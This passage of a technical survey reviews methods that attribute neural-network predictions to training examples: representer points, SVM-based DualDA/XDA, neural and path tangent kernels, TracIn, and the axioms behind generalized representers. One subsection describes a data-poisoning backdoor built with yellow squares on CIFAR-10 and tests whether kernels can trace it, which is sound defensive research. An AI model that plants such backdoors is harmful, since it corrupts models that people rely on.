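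In practice, the local Jacobian expansion picks almost the same images as influence functions. Sui and colleagues show the four most excitatory and four most inhibitory training images for each of three test images. Of the 24 images chosen by the local Jacobian expansion, 22 also appear in the corresponding lists from influence functions, and none appear in those from representer points. The new method is therefore closer to influence functions for the last layer than to a corrected version of representer points.

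The inverse Hessian is probably what makes the lists specific to each test image. Sui and colleagues say it keeps a few training examples with large errors from dominating. It also magnifies directions in which the training features hardly vary, which after a partial collapse contain most of the remaining differences within a class. Some of those differences may be noise. For a film review that begins with "This", the top three training reviews do too. Sui and colleagues suggest that the network might associate such openings with praise, though reviews commonly begin with that word.

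The method also requires H to be invertible. Sui and colleagues assume that the loss is strictly convex in the last layer's weights, which is not true of softmax cross-entropy without a penalty. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits for an example equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse. For losses that are not convex, they suggest a damping term, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of H. An L2 penalty changes H in the same way, so the damping strength is a setting much like λ, and the step-size check does not show how sensitive the lists are to it. H can also be very large. A last layer with 2,048 features and 50 classes has 102,400 weights, so H has about ten billion entries.

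Sui and colleagues also warn that early stopping can violate the assumption that training has nearly converged. If the gradient G at W is nonzero, the sum differs from the logits by H⁻¹Gφ(x).

### A support vector machine as the last layer

Yolcu and colleagues' method, which they first called DualView and now call DualDA, keeps the network's feature extractor and replaces its last layer with a support vector machine (SVM). For two classes, an SVM places the boundary so that the gap between it and the nearest training examples, the margin, is as wide as possible. They use a version for many classes by Crammer and Singer, which asks that the score for an example's correct class exceed the score for every other class by at least 1. Real data rarely allow this for every example, so example i may fall short by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0. The SVM minimises

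½‖W‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ,

subject to

(score for the correct class) − (score for class c) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

for every example i and every other class c. The parameter C sets how soft the margin is. A small C makes shortfalls cheap, and a large one makes them expensive.

The problem has a dual form, in which each training example has a budget C to divide among the classes. Write β(i, c) for the amount that example i places on class c. These amounts are never negative, and they sum to C for each example. The weights of example i are

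- α(i, c) = C − β(i, c), if c is the example's correct class
- α(i, c) = −β(i, c), for any other class.

Its contribution to the score for class c is α(i, c) φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), and the contributions sum exactly to the SVM's score.

Most training examples may have no weight. If an example's correct class leads every other class by more than 1, the example satisfies its constraints strictly, so their dual variables are zero. The example's whole budget stays on its correct class, and all its weights are zero. The support vectors, which are the examples that affect the solution, lead by 1 or less. If an example leads by less than 1 and has a single strongest rival class, its whole budget goes to that rival. The example then has weight C for its own class, −C for the rival and 0 for all other classes. An example that leads by exactly 1 can divide its budget, so its weights can lie anywhere between these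 two cases.

Yolcu and colleagues point out that the same weights follow from the representer formula with a different loss. Dividing the SVM's objective by Cn gives an average loss plus λ‖W‖² with λ = 1/(2Cn), so the factor 1/(2λn) in the representer weights is C. The loss is the shortfall ξᵢ, or hinge loss. Away from its kinks, its derivative with respect to any logit is −1, 0 or 1. A training image that just misses the required lead therefore has the same weight as one the SVM gets badly wrong. In representer points trained on the labels, the badly misclassified image would have a much larger weight. Support vectors inside the margin are ranked only by their similarity to the test image, so the SVM should be less prone to showing the same high-loss images every time.

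### How C controls the length of the list

When C is small, the penalty keeps the weights in W so small that few examples reach a lead of 1, and nearly all of them become support vectors. As C grows, more examples move beyond the margin and drop out of the sum. In the preprint's experiments on AwA2, an updated version of Animals with Attributes, the highest-ranked 0.1% of training images accounted for practically all of the attribution at C = 0.1. At C = 10⁻⁵, the contributions were slightly less concentrated than those of representer points. As C rose, the total size of the negative contributions also came closer to that of the positive ones, so the surrogate's score was increasingly a small difference between two large sums.

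Yolcu and colleagues also tried shortening the list by computing representer points and deleting the small weights, keeping as many per class as the SVM had support vectors. The shortened surrogate quickly stopped resembling the network, although the effect was smaller on CIFAR-10. An SVM does better because its training chooses the nonzero weights to work without the other examples.

Since C = 1/(2λn), a user who chooses C is still choosing λ. Yolcu and colleagues found that the best value depended on both the dataset and the purpose. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they planted a shortcut in some images and tested whether the method could trace predictions back to them. It failed at C = 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ but succeeded perfectly at C = 10⁻⁹. Values that left few support vectors could also lower the SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AwA2. If a class has only a handful of support vectors,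 the explanations for its test images will list many of the same training examples, whatever the loss function.

### Why an SVM might resemble the network

Yolcu and colleagues justify the choice of surrogate with research on what gradient descent converges to. Soudry and colleagues (2018) studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss on linearly separable data. The loss has no minimum in this case, because larger weights always lower it. The weights grow without limit, but their direction slowly approaches that of the maximum-margin SVM. This is because each example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so after long training almost all of the remaining gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary. Lyu and Li (2019) extended the margin result to a class of deep networks, although gradient descent on those networks may not reach the best possible solution.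 *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) describes a similar trend late in training, where the margin keeps growing until the features reach their class centres.

The argument is strongest for networks trained for a very long time, but features also collapse in these networks, which creates a difficulty that Yolcu and colleagues do not address. If all the training images of a class had identical features, the SVM could divide the class's weight among them in many ways without changing W or any score, so the choice of support vectors would be partly arbitrary. When the features are nearly identical, tiny differences between images determine the choice.

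A more basic limitation is that Yolcu and colleagues fit the SVM to the training labels, whereas Yeh and colleagues fit their surrogate for finished networks to the network's outputs, including its mistakes. If a training image of a wolf is labeled "fox" and the network classifies it as a wolf, the SVM is still trained to classify it as a fox. Fitting the SVM to the network's predicted classes would remove this conflict, but the SVM would still not take the network's confidence into account.

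Yolcu and colleagues checked the resemblance on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AwA2 by comparing the directions of the two last layers, the directions of the logits, and the predicted classes. Agreement was high overall and about as good as for representer points, and most of the agreement measures peaked at C = 10⁻³. However, comparing directions ignores size. SVM training does not reward a lead much beyond 1, while a confident network may have a lead of 8 or more, so their logits can point the same way but differ greatly in scale. The contributions sum exactly to the SVM's score, but showing how close that score is to the network's logit would require comparing sizes.

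### Contributions and removals in an SVM

Yolcu and colleagues state a theorem linking their contributions to influence functions. By their theorem, slightly reducing the importance of a training example changes the SVM's scores in proportion to that example's contributions, provided the example does not lie exactly on the margin. If this were always true, the contributions would describe both each example's share of the score and the effects of small changes to the training data.

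The proof treats the Hessian as the identity matrix because the hinge loss is piecewise linear, so only the penalty ½‖W‖² is curved. But the total loss has a kink wherever a training example lies exactly on the margin, and fitted SVMs usually have examples there. When another example loses importance, the weights of the examples on the margin can rise to compensate, and the proof omits this effect.

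A counterexample to the theorem is an SVM with one feature, two classes and C = 0.5, trained on two examples of class 1 with features 1 and 0.5. The fitted weights are w = 0.5 for class 1 and w = −0.5 for class 2. The example with feature 1 lies exactly on the margin, and the other lies inside it. For a test input with feature 1, the score for class 1 is 0.5, and each training example contributes 0.25. According to the theorem, reducing the importance of the example with feature 0.5 should lower this score, but the score stays the same even if one removes that example and fits the SVM again, because the weight of the remaining example rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that no training example lies on the margin.

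### From training images to pixels

A list of training images does not show what they have in common with the test image. Yolcu and colleagues address this with a second method, XDA, based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards one layer at a time. At each layer, a fixed rule divides each unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, roughly preserving the total. Each pixel ends up with a share of the output, and these shares form a heat map.

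XDA applies the technique to one training example's contribution at a time. The contribution is a sum over the p features,

α(i, c) Σⱼ φⱼ(xᵢ) φⱼ(x),

and each term can go backwards along two routes, through the network's activations on the test image or through its activations on the training image. Each pair of images therefore gets two heat maps, one showing which parts of the test image matter for the contribution and one showing which parts of the training image do. The second is the sort of map that the reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper had asked for. Adding up the test-image maps over all training examples approximately recovers the ordinary heat map for the prediction. The maps depend on the propagation rules, and for the larger network in these examples Yolcu and colleagues chose a rule for the first ten layers partly because it made the maps easier to read.

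Their main example is an AwA2 photograph that a VGG-16 network correctly classified as a wolf. In the ordinary heat map, the ears and fur supported "wolf", but the eyes and snout counted against it, which is odd for such distinctive features. The separate maps suggest why. The most excitatory training images were all wolves, and when a training wolf's face was clearly visible, the test wolf's face counted in favour of "wolf". The most inhibitory images were all foxes, and their negative contributions came mainly from the eyes and snout. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the network associated this kind of face more with foxes than with wolves.

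They also altered a test image, a handwritten 2. Of its five most excitatory training images, the top three shared its upper arc and the other two did not. Erasing the arc reduced the top three contributions by about 67% on average and the other two by about 51%, which moved those two into second and third place. Erasing the base instead reduced the top three by about 60% and the other two by about 70%. These changes are consistent with the heat maps, but the differences are modest and come from one test image. The training set was also unchanged, so the test shows how the surrogate compares images, not what the network would have learned without those five examples.

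### What the SVM saves

As with representer points, each contribution takes only one dot product of last-layer features once the surrogate is built. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer features and more than 25 million parameters. Koh and Liang's original algorithm for influence functions can in principle involve all of these parameters. The abstract of the journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025), reports explanations up to 4,100,000 times faster than the original influence functions algorithm and up to 11,000 times faster than its most efficient approximation.

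The preprint gives the details behind the same two figures. On one A100 graphics processor, DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image. The original algorithm took 35 minutes per image on AwA2, or almost seven weeks for 2,000 images, even though Yolcu and colleagues applied it only to the last layer. These speed-ups leave out preparation, which for DualDA means storing features and fitting the SVM. With preparation included and spread over 2,000 test images, DualDA was still faster than the most efficient version of influence functions, by a factor of 175 on MNIST, 383 on CIFAR-10 and 520 on AwA2. For somebody who wants to explain only a few predictions, preparation would take up most of the time.

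DualDA also needs to store features only for the support vectors. TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues' method, stores gradients from several stages of training, and its data took up 370 to 1,750 times as much space as DualDA's.

Fitting the SVM is the bottleneck. In the worst case, fitting time grows between linearly and quadratically with the number of training examples, and the standard algorithm processes examples one at a time, so a GPU speeds it up little. Yolcu and colleagues report that stopping the algorithm early still gives useful results. With representer points, stopping early leaves a nonzero gradient, so the contributions of the training examples no longer add up to the surrogate's score. SVM algorithms that work on the dual variables avoid this problem because they build W from the weighted examples at every step, so the contributions add up to the surrogate's score even when fitting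 stops early.

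## Surrogates built from the gradients of the whole network

Representer points, the local Jacobian expansion and DualDA all take the last-layer features φ(x) as given. But the training examples also shaped the earlier layers, which contain most of a deep network's parameters. If an early layer learned to detect antlers from some photographs of deer, a decomposition of the last layer leaves out that contribution. It also cannot distinguish two images with the same last-layer features, even if the earlier layers respond to them very differently. Measuring similarity with gradients of the whole network takes the earlier layers into account.

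### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with one output f(x), the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all of the network's parameters θ. A training step that raises the output at x′ moves the parameters along ∇f(x′), so for a small step the output at x changes in proportion to K(x, x′). Two inputs are similar in this sense if training on one changes the prediction for the other.

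A network with only three parameters shows what the kernel contains. Let f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ form the first layer and a is the last. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = (b·x)(b·x′) + a²(x·x′).

The first term is the last-layer kernel, because b·x is the only last-layer feature. The second term comes from the first layer. If b₂ is zero, two inputs that differ only in x₂ have the same last-layer feature, but the second term still distinguishes them. Engel and colleagues note that the last-layer kernel is a component of the tangent kernel in any network that ends in a fully connected layer.

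### When a network equals its kernel machine

The tangent kernel depends on θ, so it normally changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width, meaning infinitely many units in each hidden layer. So many parameters then share the work of fitting the data that each one barely moves, and the network is in effect linear in its parameters:

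f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where f₀ and θ₀ are the network and its parameters before training. If gradient descent on the squared error runs to the end, the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), with α = K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of similarities between training examples, and y − f₀ lists the errors on those examples before training. Apart from the initial output f₀(x), this is an ordinary kernel machine, and it accounts for every layer.

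Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change as they learn features. In the three-parameter network, if the labels depend only on x₁, training increases b₁, and the kernel gradually weights agreement on x₁ more heavily than agreement on x₂. A constant kernel rules out this kind of learning, according to *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021). *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues for a narrower version of that claim, partly because regression with the fixed kernel can still fit complex functions.

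Several experiments suggest that the infinite-width kernel, or the kernel at the start of training, is a poor stand-in for a trained network:

- *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reports that standard training diverges from the linear approximation, with a rapid transition in the first few passes through the data.
- *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that, as the training set grows, kernel machines of this kind can improve more slowly than the network.
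- Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, added a layer to a network and updated its kernel to match, but the errors of the two did not change in matching ways. A kernel that takes no account of training gave errors very close to those of the tangent kernel.

Training a classifier with cross-entropy keeps making its parameters larger even after it classifies every training example correctly. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved for fully connected and residual networks that if this training continues indefinitely, the kernel moves away from its infinite-width limit, however wide the network is. Their proof does not establish how far the kernel moves in a training run of ordinary length.

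Fine-tuning is a more favourable case for linear approximation, since a pretrained network already has useful features and its parameters need not move far. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters and bound the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation. They note that the penalty is needed because earlier experiments found that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay close to linear. If the penalty is too strong, the network may learn the new task badly.

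For a network trained from scratch, one can compute the kernel from the gradients after training, when it reflects what the network has learned. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares kernels from before and after training on a network that predicts the critical temperatures of materials. Kernel regression had an error of 21.7 kelvin with the kernel from before training and 2.24 with the trained kernel, close to the network's own error of 2.11. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, gives more direct evidence that the trained kernel contains learned features. In small networks that add numbers in modular arithmetic, the kernel's main directions align with the features the networks are known to use.

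*Limitations of the NTK* finds that even a kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed number of examples improves more slowly with additional data than the network does. Like similar accuracy, similar errors are only weak evidence that a surrogate makes the same predictions as the network.

### A surrogate on the trained kernel

Engel and colleagues wanted a surrogate that matches a classifier's individual outputs. They write it as WK(x, X) + b, where K(x, X) lists the similarities of x to all n training examples, b has one offset per class, and W here holds one weight for each class and training example. The contribution of example i to class c is then

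α(i, c) K(xᵢ, x) + b_c/n,

where α(i, c) is the corresponding entry of W. They fit the weights and offsets to the training labels with the cross-entropy loss. Unlike representer points, these contributions add up to the surrogate's logit even if the fit has not converged.

The full tangent kernel of a classifier has an entry for every pair of inputs and every pair of classes. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, that makes 250 billion entries. Engel and colleagues' trace kernel is a hundred times smaller. It compares gradients only within the same class and adds up the results:

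K(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x)·g_c(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖),

where g_c(x) is the gradient of the logit for class c, and g(x) joins the gradients for all classes into one long vector. Dividing by the lengths turns the similarity into a cosine, which is 1 for identical inputs. Without this normalisation, training examples with large gradients could dominate the kernel.

Each gradient still has as many entries as the network has parameters, so Engel and colleagues multiply the gradients by a random matrix to compress each one to 10,240 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, and in their experiments large differences from the exact kernel were rare. Their least computationally demanding version, the projected pseudo kernel, sums the logits before taking the gradient. Each input then requires one gradient instead of one per class, but the kernel also includes products of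 gradients from different classes.

Computing the full trace kernel for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 389 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 1.12 hours for the projected trace kernel and 7.4 minutes for the projected pseudo kernel. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the full trace kernel took 1,200 hours, the projected trace kernel 22 minutes and the projected pseudo kernel 12 minutes. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trace kernel for networks with few outputs. For networks with many outputs, the pseudo kernel may be the only one that is practical to compute.

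### How closely the surrogate follows the network

Engel and colleagues measure faithfulness with Kendall's rank correlation between the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to the correct class of each test input. The correlation is the share of input pairs for which the two models agree on which input gets the higher probability, minus the share for which they disagree.

Yeh and colleagues had used Pearson's correlation, which can be close to 1 just because the classifications are confident. Engel and colleagues compare it with Kendall's correlation on two unrelated models that almost always classify correctly in a two-class problem, with outputs scattered slightly around 0 and 1. Pearson's correlation is close to 1, but Kendall's is only about 0.5 because the outputs around each value are in random order.

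That 0.5 depends on half the outputs being near 0 and half near 1. The probability of the correct class is near 1 for most inputs, so chance agreement may be lower in the actual experiments. But two networks trained separately on the same data probably do poorly on many of the same inputs, which would raise the agreement. The correlation between two such networks would be a more informative baseline than 0 or 0.5.

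Over eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlations with the trace kernel ranged from 0.700 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 to 0.882 for a small convolutional network that separates two classes of clothing. Ignoring ties, these correlations mean that the network and surrogate put 85% and 94% of pairs in the same order. Their test accuracies differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The next table compares six kernels on two of the networks. "Shared errors" is the share of test inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, out of those that either model gets wrong.

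| Kernel | ResNet-18: rank correlation | ResNet-18: shared errors | BERT: rank correlation | BERT: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Trace, projected | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo, projected | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Features from many layers | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last layer only | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

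The trace kernel achieves a clearly higher rank correlation than the last-layer kernel, and projection lowers it only slightly. But on ResNet-18, a kernel that compares features from many layers does almost as well, so much of the gain there may come from using more layers rather than from using gradients. Normalisation also matters, since without it the trace kernel is only slightly ahead of the last-layer kernel on ResNet-18 and no better on BERT. The ranking is different when the surrogates are compared by the errors they share with the network. On BERT, the last-layer surrogate repeats the network's mistakes more often than any other.

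The ranking also depends on how one fits the surrogate. Engel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the network's outputs as targets instead of the labels, much as Yeh and colleagues had done for already trained networks. On ResNet-18, the trace kernel's correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.442, while the last-layer kernel's stayed at 0.63 and the projected pseudo kernel's rose to 0.67. The trace kernel's drop is surprising, because one would expect fitting to the outputs to bring the surrogate closer to the network. Engel and colleagues speculate that fitting to the labels works better because the surrogate then solves the same optimisation problem as the network. I would not put much weight on the trace kernel's lead until somebody explains this result.

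The agreement also breaks down on unusual inputs. Engel and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, built support vector machines on the networks' tangent kernels, and attacked both with small image changes chosen to cause errors. The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks.

*Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* (2023) argues for keeping the last-layer kernel, which takes far less computation than a kernel built from the whole network's gradients and appears to predict more accurately than the network it comes from. That extra accuracy is useful if the surrogate will replace the network, but it is a drawback in an explanation, because a surrogate that corrects the network's errors cannot account for them.

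### Tracing poisoned images

Engel and colleagues also tested whether the kernels can be used to trace bad behaviour to the training images that cause it. They put a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as one target class. A network trained on this data gives the target label to any image with a yellow square. For each test image, with or without a square, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three of them had squares.

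Every kernel except the last-layer kernel had a precision (the share of flagged images that had squares) and a recall (the share of images with squares that it flagged) above 99%. The last-layer kernel's reported precision is 1.65% and its reported recall is 50.61%. These two figures cannot both be right if the test sets with and without squares were equally large, as the description implies, because they would require about 30 false alarms for every image with a square. They may have been swapped. If so, the kernel still failed, because it flagged hardly any images and about half of those had no square.

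The failure makes sense because the network has to give the same label to images with yellow squares and to ordinary images of the target class, so its last layer doesn't have to represent them differently. The earlier layers must still detect the square, and kernels that include those layers can reflect its presence.

This test uses only similarities, without the fitted weights, so success in it is weak evidence for the surrogate. The trace kernel's correlation with the network was 0.643 on clean test images and 0.569 on poisoned ones, lower than in any of the eight earlier experiments. Without normalisation, the kernel's correlations were 0.344 and 0.125, yet it traced the poisoned images almost perfectly.

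### Adding up the whole training path

A kernel computed at the end of training describes only the network's final parameters. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) accounts for the whole path the parameters take during training, which removes the need to fit a surrogate. Suppose the training steps are infinitely small, so that the parameters change continuously in time t, and let ℓᵢ(t) be the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the network's output on that example.

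1. Gradient descent moves the parameters at the rate dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t)∇f(xᵢ).
2. By the chain rule, the output at a test input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t)Kₜ(xᵢ, x), where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t.
3. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(t)Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt.

Each training example has one term, which measures how much its gradients moved this output. The formula does not require a penalty, a stationary point or infinite width.

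To put this in the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel integrated over training, ∫ Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt. The weight αᵢ is the example's term divided by the path kernel. This makes it an average of −ℓᵢ(t) over training, weighted by how similar the example was to x at each moment. The average depends on x, so αᵢ changes with the test input, unlike the fixed weights of an ordinary kernel machine.

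For example, suppose training lasts two units of time. For one training example, −ℓᵢ is 1 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second, because by then the network has almost fitted the example. The example's similarity to test input A is 2 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and its similarity to test input B is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The path kernel is 2 for both inputs, but the example contributes 2 to the output for A and only 0.2 to the output for B, so its weight is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. The weight would be the same for both inputs if the tangent kernel stayed constant, as it does in linear models and at infinite width.

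Domingos acknowledges this difference but still concludes that deep networks essentially memorise their training data and compare new inputs with it, which casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations. The formula does not settle whether they do, because the path kernel depends on the training data and nobody can compute it without first training the network. What the network has learned about which inputs are alike may therefore be part of the kernel.

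### From infinitely small steps to real training

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the continuous formula is only approximate. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) made it exact in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. Within each step, they hold the training examples' gradients fixed, since gradient descent computes them once, and average the test input's gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, they needed 200 points per step to approximate this average well. With only one point, the sum matched the network's outputs poorly.

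They also obtained fixed weights by counting the softmax and logarithm as part of the network. The output for each class is then a log-probability, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the output for the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the outputs is −1 for that class and 0 for the others throughout training, so the weights never change. However, the size of the error now affects the kernel instead, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes certain. The kernel also has to treat training and test inputs differently, so a copy of a training image can have a different similarity when used as a test input.

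More than one exact sum is possible. Bell and colleagues point out that one could connect the parameters before and after a step by changing them one at a time instead of along a straight line. This would give the same total but a different kernel and, in general, a different share for each example. The differences should be small when the steps are small.

More recent works extend the formula to the optimisers that people use in practice. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers AdamW, which rescales each parameter's steps and keeps a running average of past gradients, so an example continues to affect the network after the step that used it. AdamW also shrinks the weights at every step, which adds a term that belongs to no training example. With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks, but with 10 points it reproduced only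 75% of the decisions of a transformer trained on modular addition. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) models the random choice of batches and describes the network's expected output, with an error proportional to the learning rate. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds terms for curvature, which the first-order formulas leave out.

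The main obstacle is the amount of storage and computation required. A network with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so saving it after each of 10,000 steps takes 400 gigabytes. The method also needs gradients for the training examples at every step and for the test input at many points between steps. If a network is downloaded after training, its path is usually not available. Eichin and colleagues found that they could leave out almost half the steps for their MNIST network and still get accurate predictions, but they describe the remaining overhead as potentially substantial.

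The sum, though exact, is not a good guide to retraining either. When Eichin and colleagues used their scores to predict the effects of training on different data, the scores did about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than those of TRAK, a method based on projected gradients. None of the methods did well. The sum describes one training run, and removing an example would have changed the path the parameters took.

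### TracIn: the path at a few checkpoints

TracIn, the method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reduces the computation needed to follow the path by using only a few points on it. It starts from an idealized case in which each training step uses one example. The influence of a training example z on a test example z′ is the total fall in the loss on z′ over all the steps that used z. Summed over all training examples, these influences equal the fall in the loss on z′ between the start and end of training.

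For a small step with learning rate η, the fall is approximately η∇L(z)·∇L(z′). On MNIST, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. The practical version evaluates the product only at checkpoints, the copies of the network that people routinely save during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ)·∇L(z′, θₖ),

where θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k. For a network with one output, the chain rule turns each product into the tangent kernel times the loss derivatives of both examples. TracIn is therefore close to Domingos's sum at a few moments, with an extra factor for the test example's loss. That factor means it requires a label for the test example, and its scores shrink when the network is already certain of the right answer.

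Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Checkpoints taken while the loss was falling fast were more informative than evenly spaced ones. Different checkpoints also carried different information. In a search for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, and a later one turned up more trucks.

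Using checkpoints instead of following every step has the advantage of giving two identical training images the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the step-by-step version almost certainly gives them different scores, because the network is usually trained on them at different times. Neither version has the problem with duplicates that leave-one-out effects have.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often compute TracIn from only the last checkpoint to save time. The score is then a single dot product of loss gradients, which overrates outliers with very large gradients. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients, as in the trace kernel, corrects this, but the scores then no longer estimate how much each example reduced the loss.

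## The common form: one weight per example times one similarity

Representer points, influence functions and TracIn are derived in very different ways, but their formulas look alike. Each measures the similarity between a training example and the test input, then multiplies it by a weight that depends on how well the model fits that example. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar call explanations of this form generalized representers. They argue that the formulas are alike because every explanation that satisfies a short list of axioms must have this form.

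### The axioms and the theorem

Let s(i → x) be the score that an explanation gives training example i for the model's output at x. If x is itself training example j, the score is s(i → j), and s(i → i) is the example's self-score. The axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the model's output, Σᵢ s(i → x) = f(x).
- Self-explanation: an example that has no effect on itself has no effect anywhere. If s(i → i) = 0, then s(i → x) = 0 for every x.
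- Symmetric zero: if two examples have nonzero self-scores and s(i → j) = 0, then s(j → i) = 0.
- Symmetric cycle: around any loop of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions. For three examples, s(1 → 2) s(2 → 3) s(3 → 1) = s(1 → 3) s(3 → 2) s(2 → 1).
- Continuity: as x′ approaches x, s(i → x′) approaches s(i → x).
- Irreducibility: for any selection of training examples, the table of their scores for one another has a determinant of at least zero.

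According to the theorem, an explanation satisfies all of these except efficiency, for every training set, exactly when

s(i → x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

for some weights αᵢ and some continuous positive-definite kernel K. Positive-definite here means that a table of similarities between inputs never has a negative eigenvalue, which is what allows K to be an inner product of feature vectors. Adding efficiency makes f a kernel machine.

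### How the cycle axiom produces a weight

A kernel gives the same similarity in both directions, so any difference between s(1 → 2) and s(2 → 1) has to come from the weights. If s(1 → 2) = 2 and s(2 → 1) = 6, example 2 must have three times the weight of example 1. If s(2 → 3) = 3 and s(3 → 2) = 2, example 3 must have two thirds of the weight of example 2, and therefore twice the weight of example 1. Comparing examples 3 and 1 directly must give the same ratio, and the cycle axiom guarantees that it does. With these numbers, the axiom becomes 2 × 3 × s(3 → 1) = s(1 → 3) × 2 × 6, so s(3 → 1) is twice s(1 → 3).

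The general proof gives a reference example the weight 1 and sets αᵢ = s(i → 1)/s(1 → i). If those scores are zero, the weight is instead the product of such ratios along a chain of examples, and the cycle axiom ensures that every chain gives the same weight. (The published definition has the fractions upside down, but the later steps use them correctly.) Dividing each example's scores by its weight then leaves a symmetric similarity. The symmetric zero axiom prevents a ratio from having a zero on only one side, and irreducibility is included to make the similarity positive-definite.

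Three training examples have nine pairwise scores, including each example's score with itself, and the cycle axiom imposes one equation on them. A hundred examples have 10,000 scores and 4,851 independent equations, so a scoring method is very unlikely to satisfy the axiom by accident. *On the spectral radius properties of a key matrix* (2023), a control theory paper that uses the same condition, notes that arbitrarily small changes to the entries can break it even in a 3 × 3 table.

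### A problem with signs

In the control theory result, a table with the cycle property splits into positive weights and a symmetric table only if it is also sign-symmetric, meaning that s(i → j) and s(j → i) always have the same sign. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar have no such axiom, and their theorem is false without one. Suppose that two training examples each have a self-score of 1, with s(1 → 2) = 1 and s(2 → 1) = −1. The determinant is 2, and the other axioms also hold. But the self-scores require both weights to be positive, so the similarity between the two examples would have to be both positive and negative. (For inputs that are single numbers, the rule s(u → x) = u|x| if u ≥ 0 and ux if u < 0 extends this counterexample to every training set.) The conflict does not appear in the proof because the proof takes an absolute value when defining an example's similarity to itself.

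Irreducibility is also too strict. For a single example, it requires a self-score of at least zero, but the theorem allows negative weights, and representer points have many of them. In the regression problem used earlier to illustrate representer points, the second example has a weight of −1.5 and a similarity of 1 to itself, so its self-score is −1.5, which violates the axiom.

We can fix both problems by reversing the sign of all of an example's scores if its self-score is negative, then requiring sign symmetry as well as non-negative determinants. For training examples with nonzero self-scores, the product form follows, possibly with negative weights. The theorem's main idea still holds, but the published axioms do not characterise representer points.

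### Are these reasonable demands?

Efficiency is easy to defend if the purpose is to split a prediction into parts. Continuity is a mild requirement for neural networks, since nearly identical test images should usually get nearly identical explanations. It is less suitable for ensembles of decision trees, whose outputs jump. No explanation of such a model can satisfy both axioms, because the scores would have to sum to a discontinuous output, and a sum of continuous scores is continuous.

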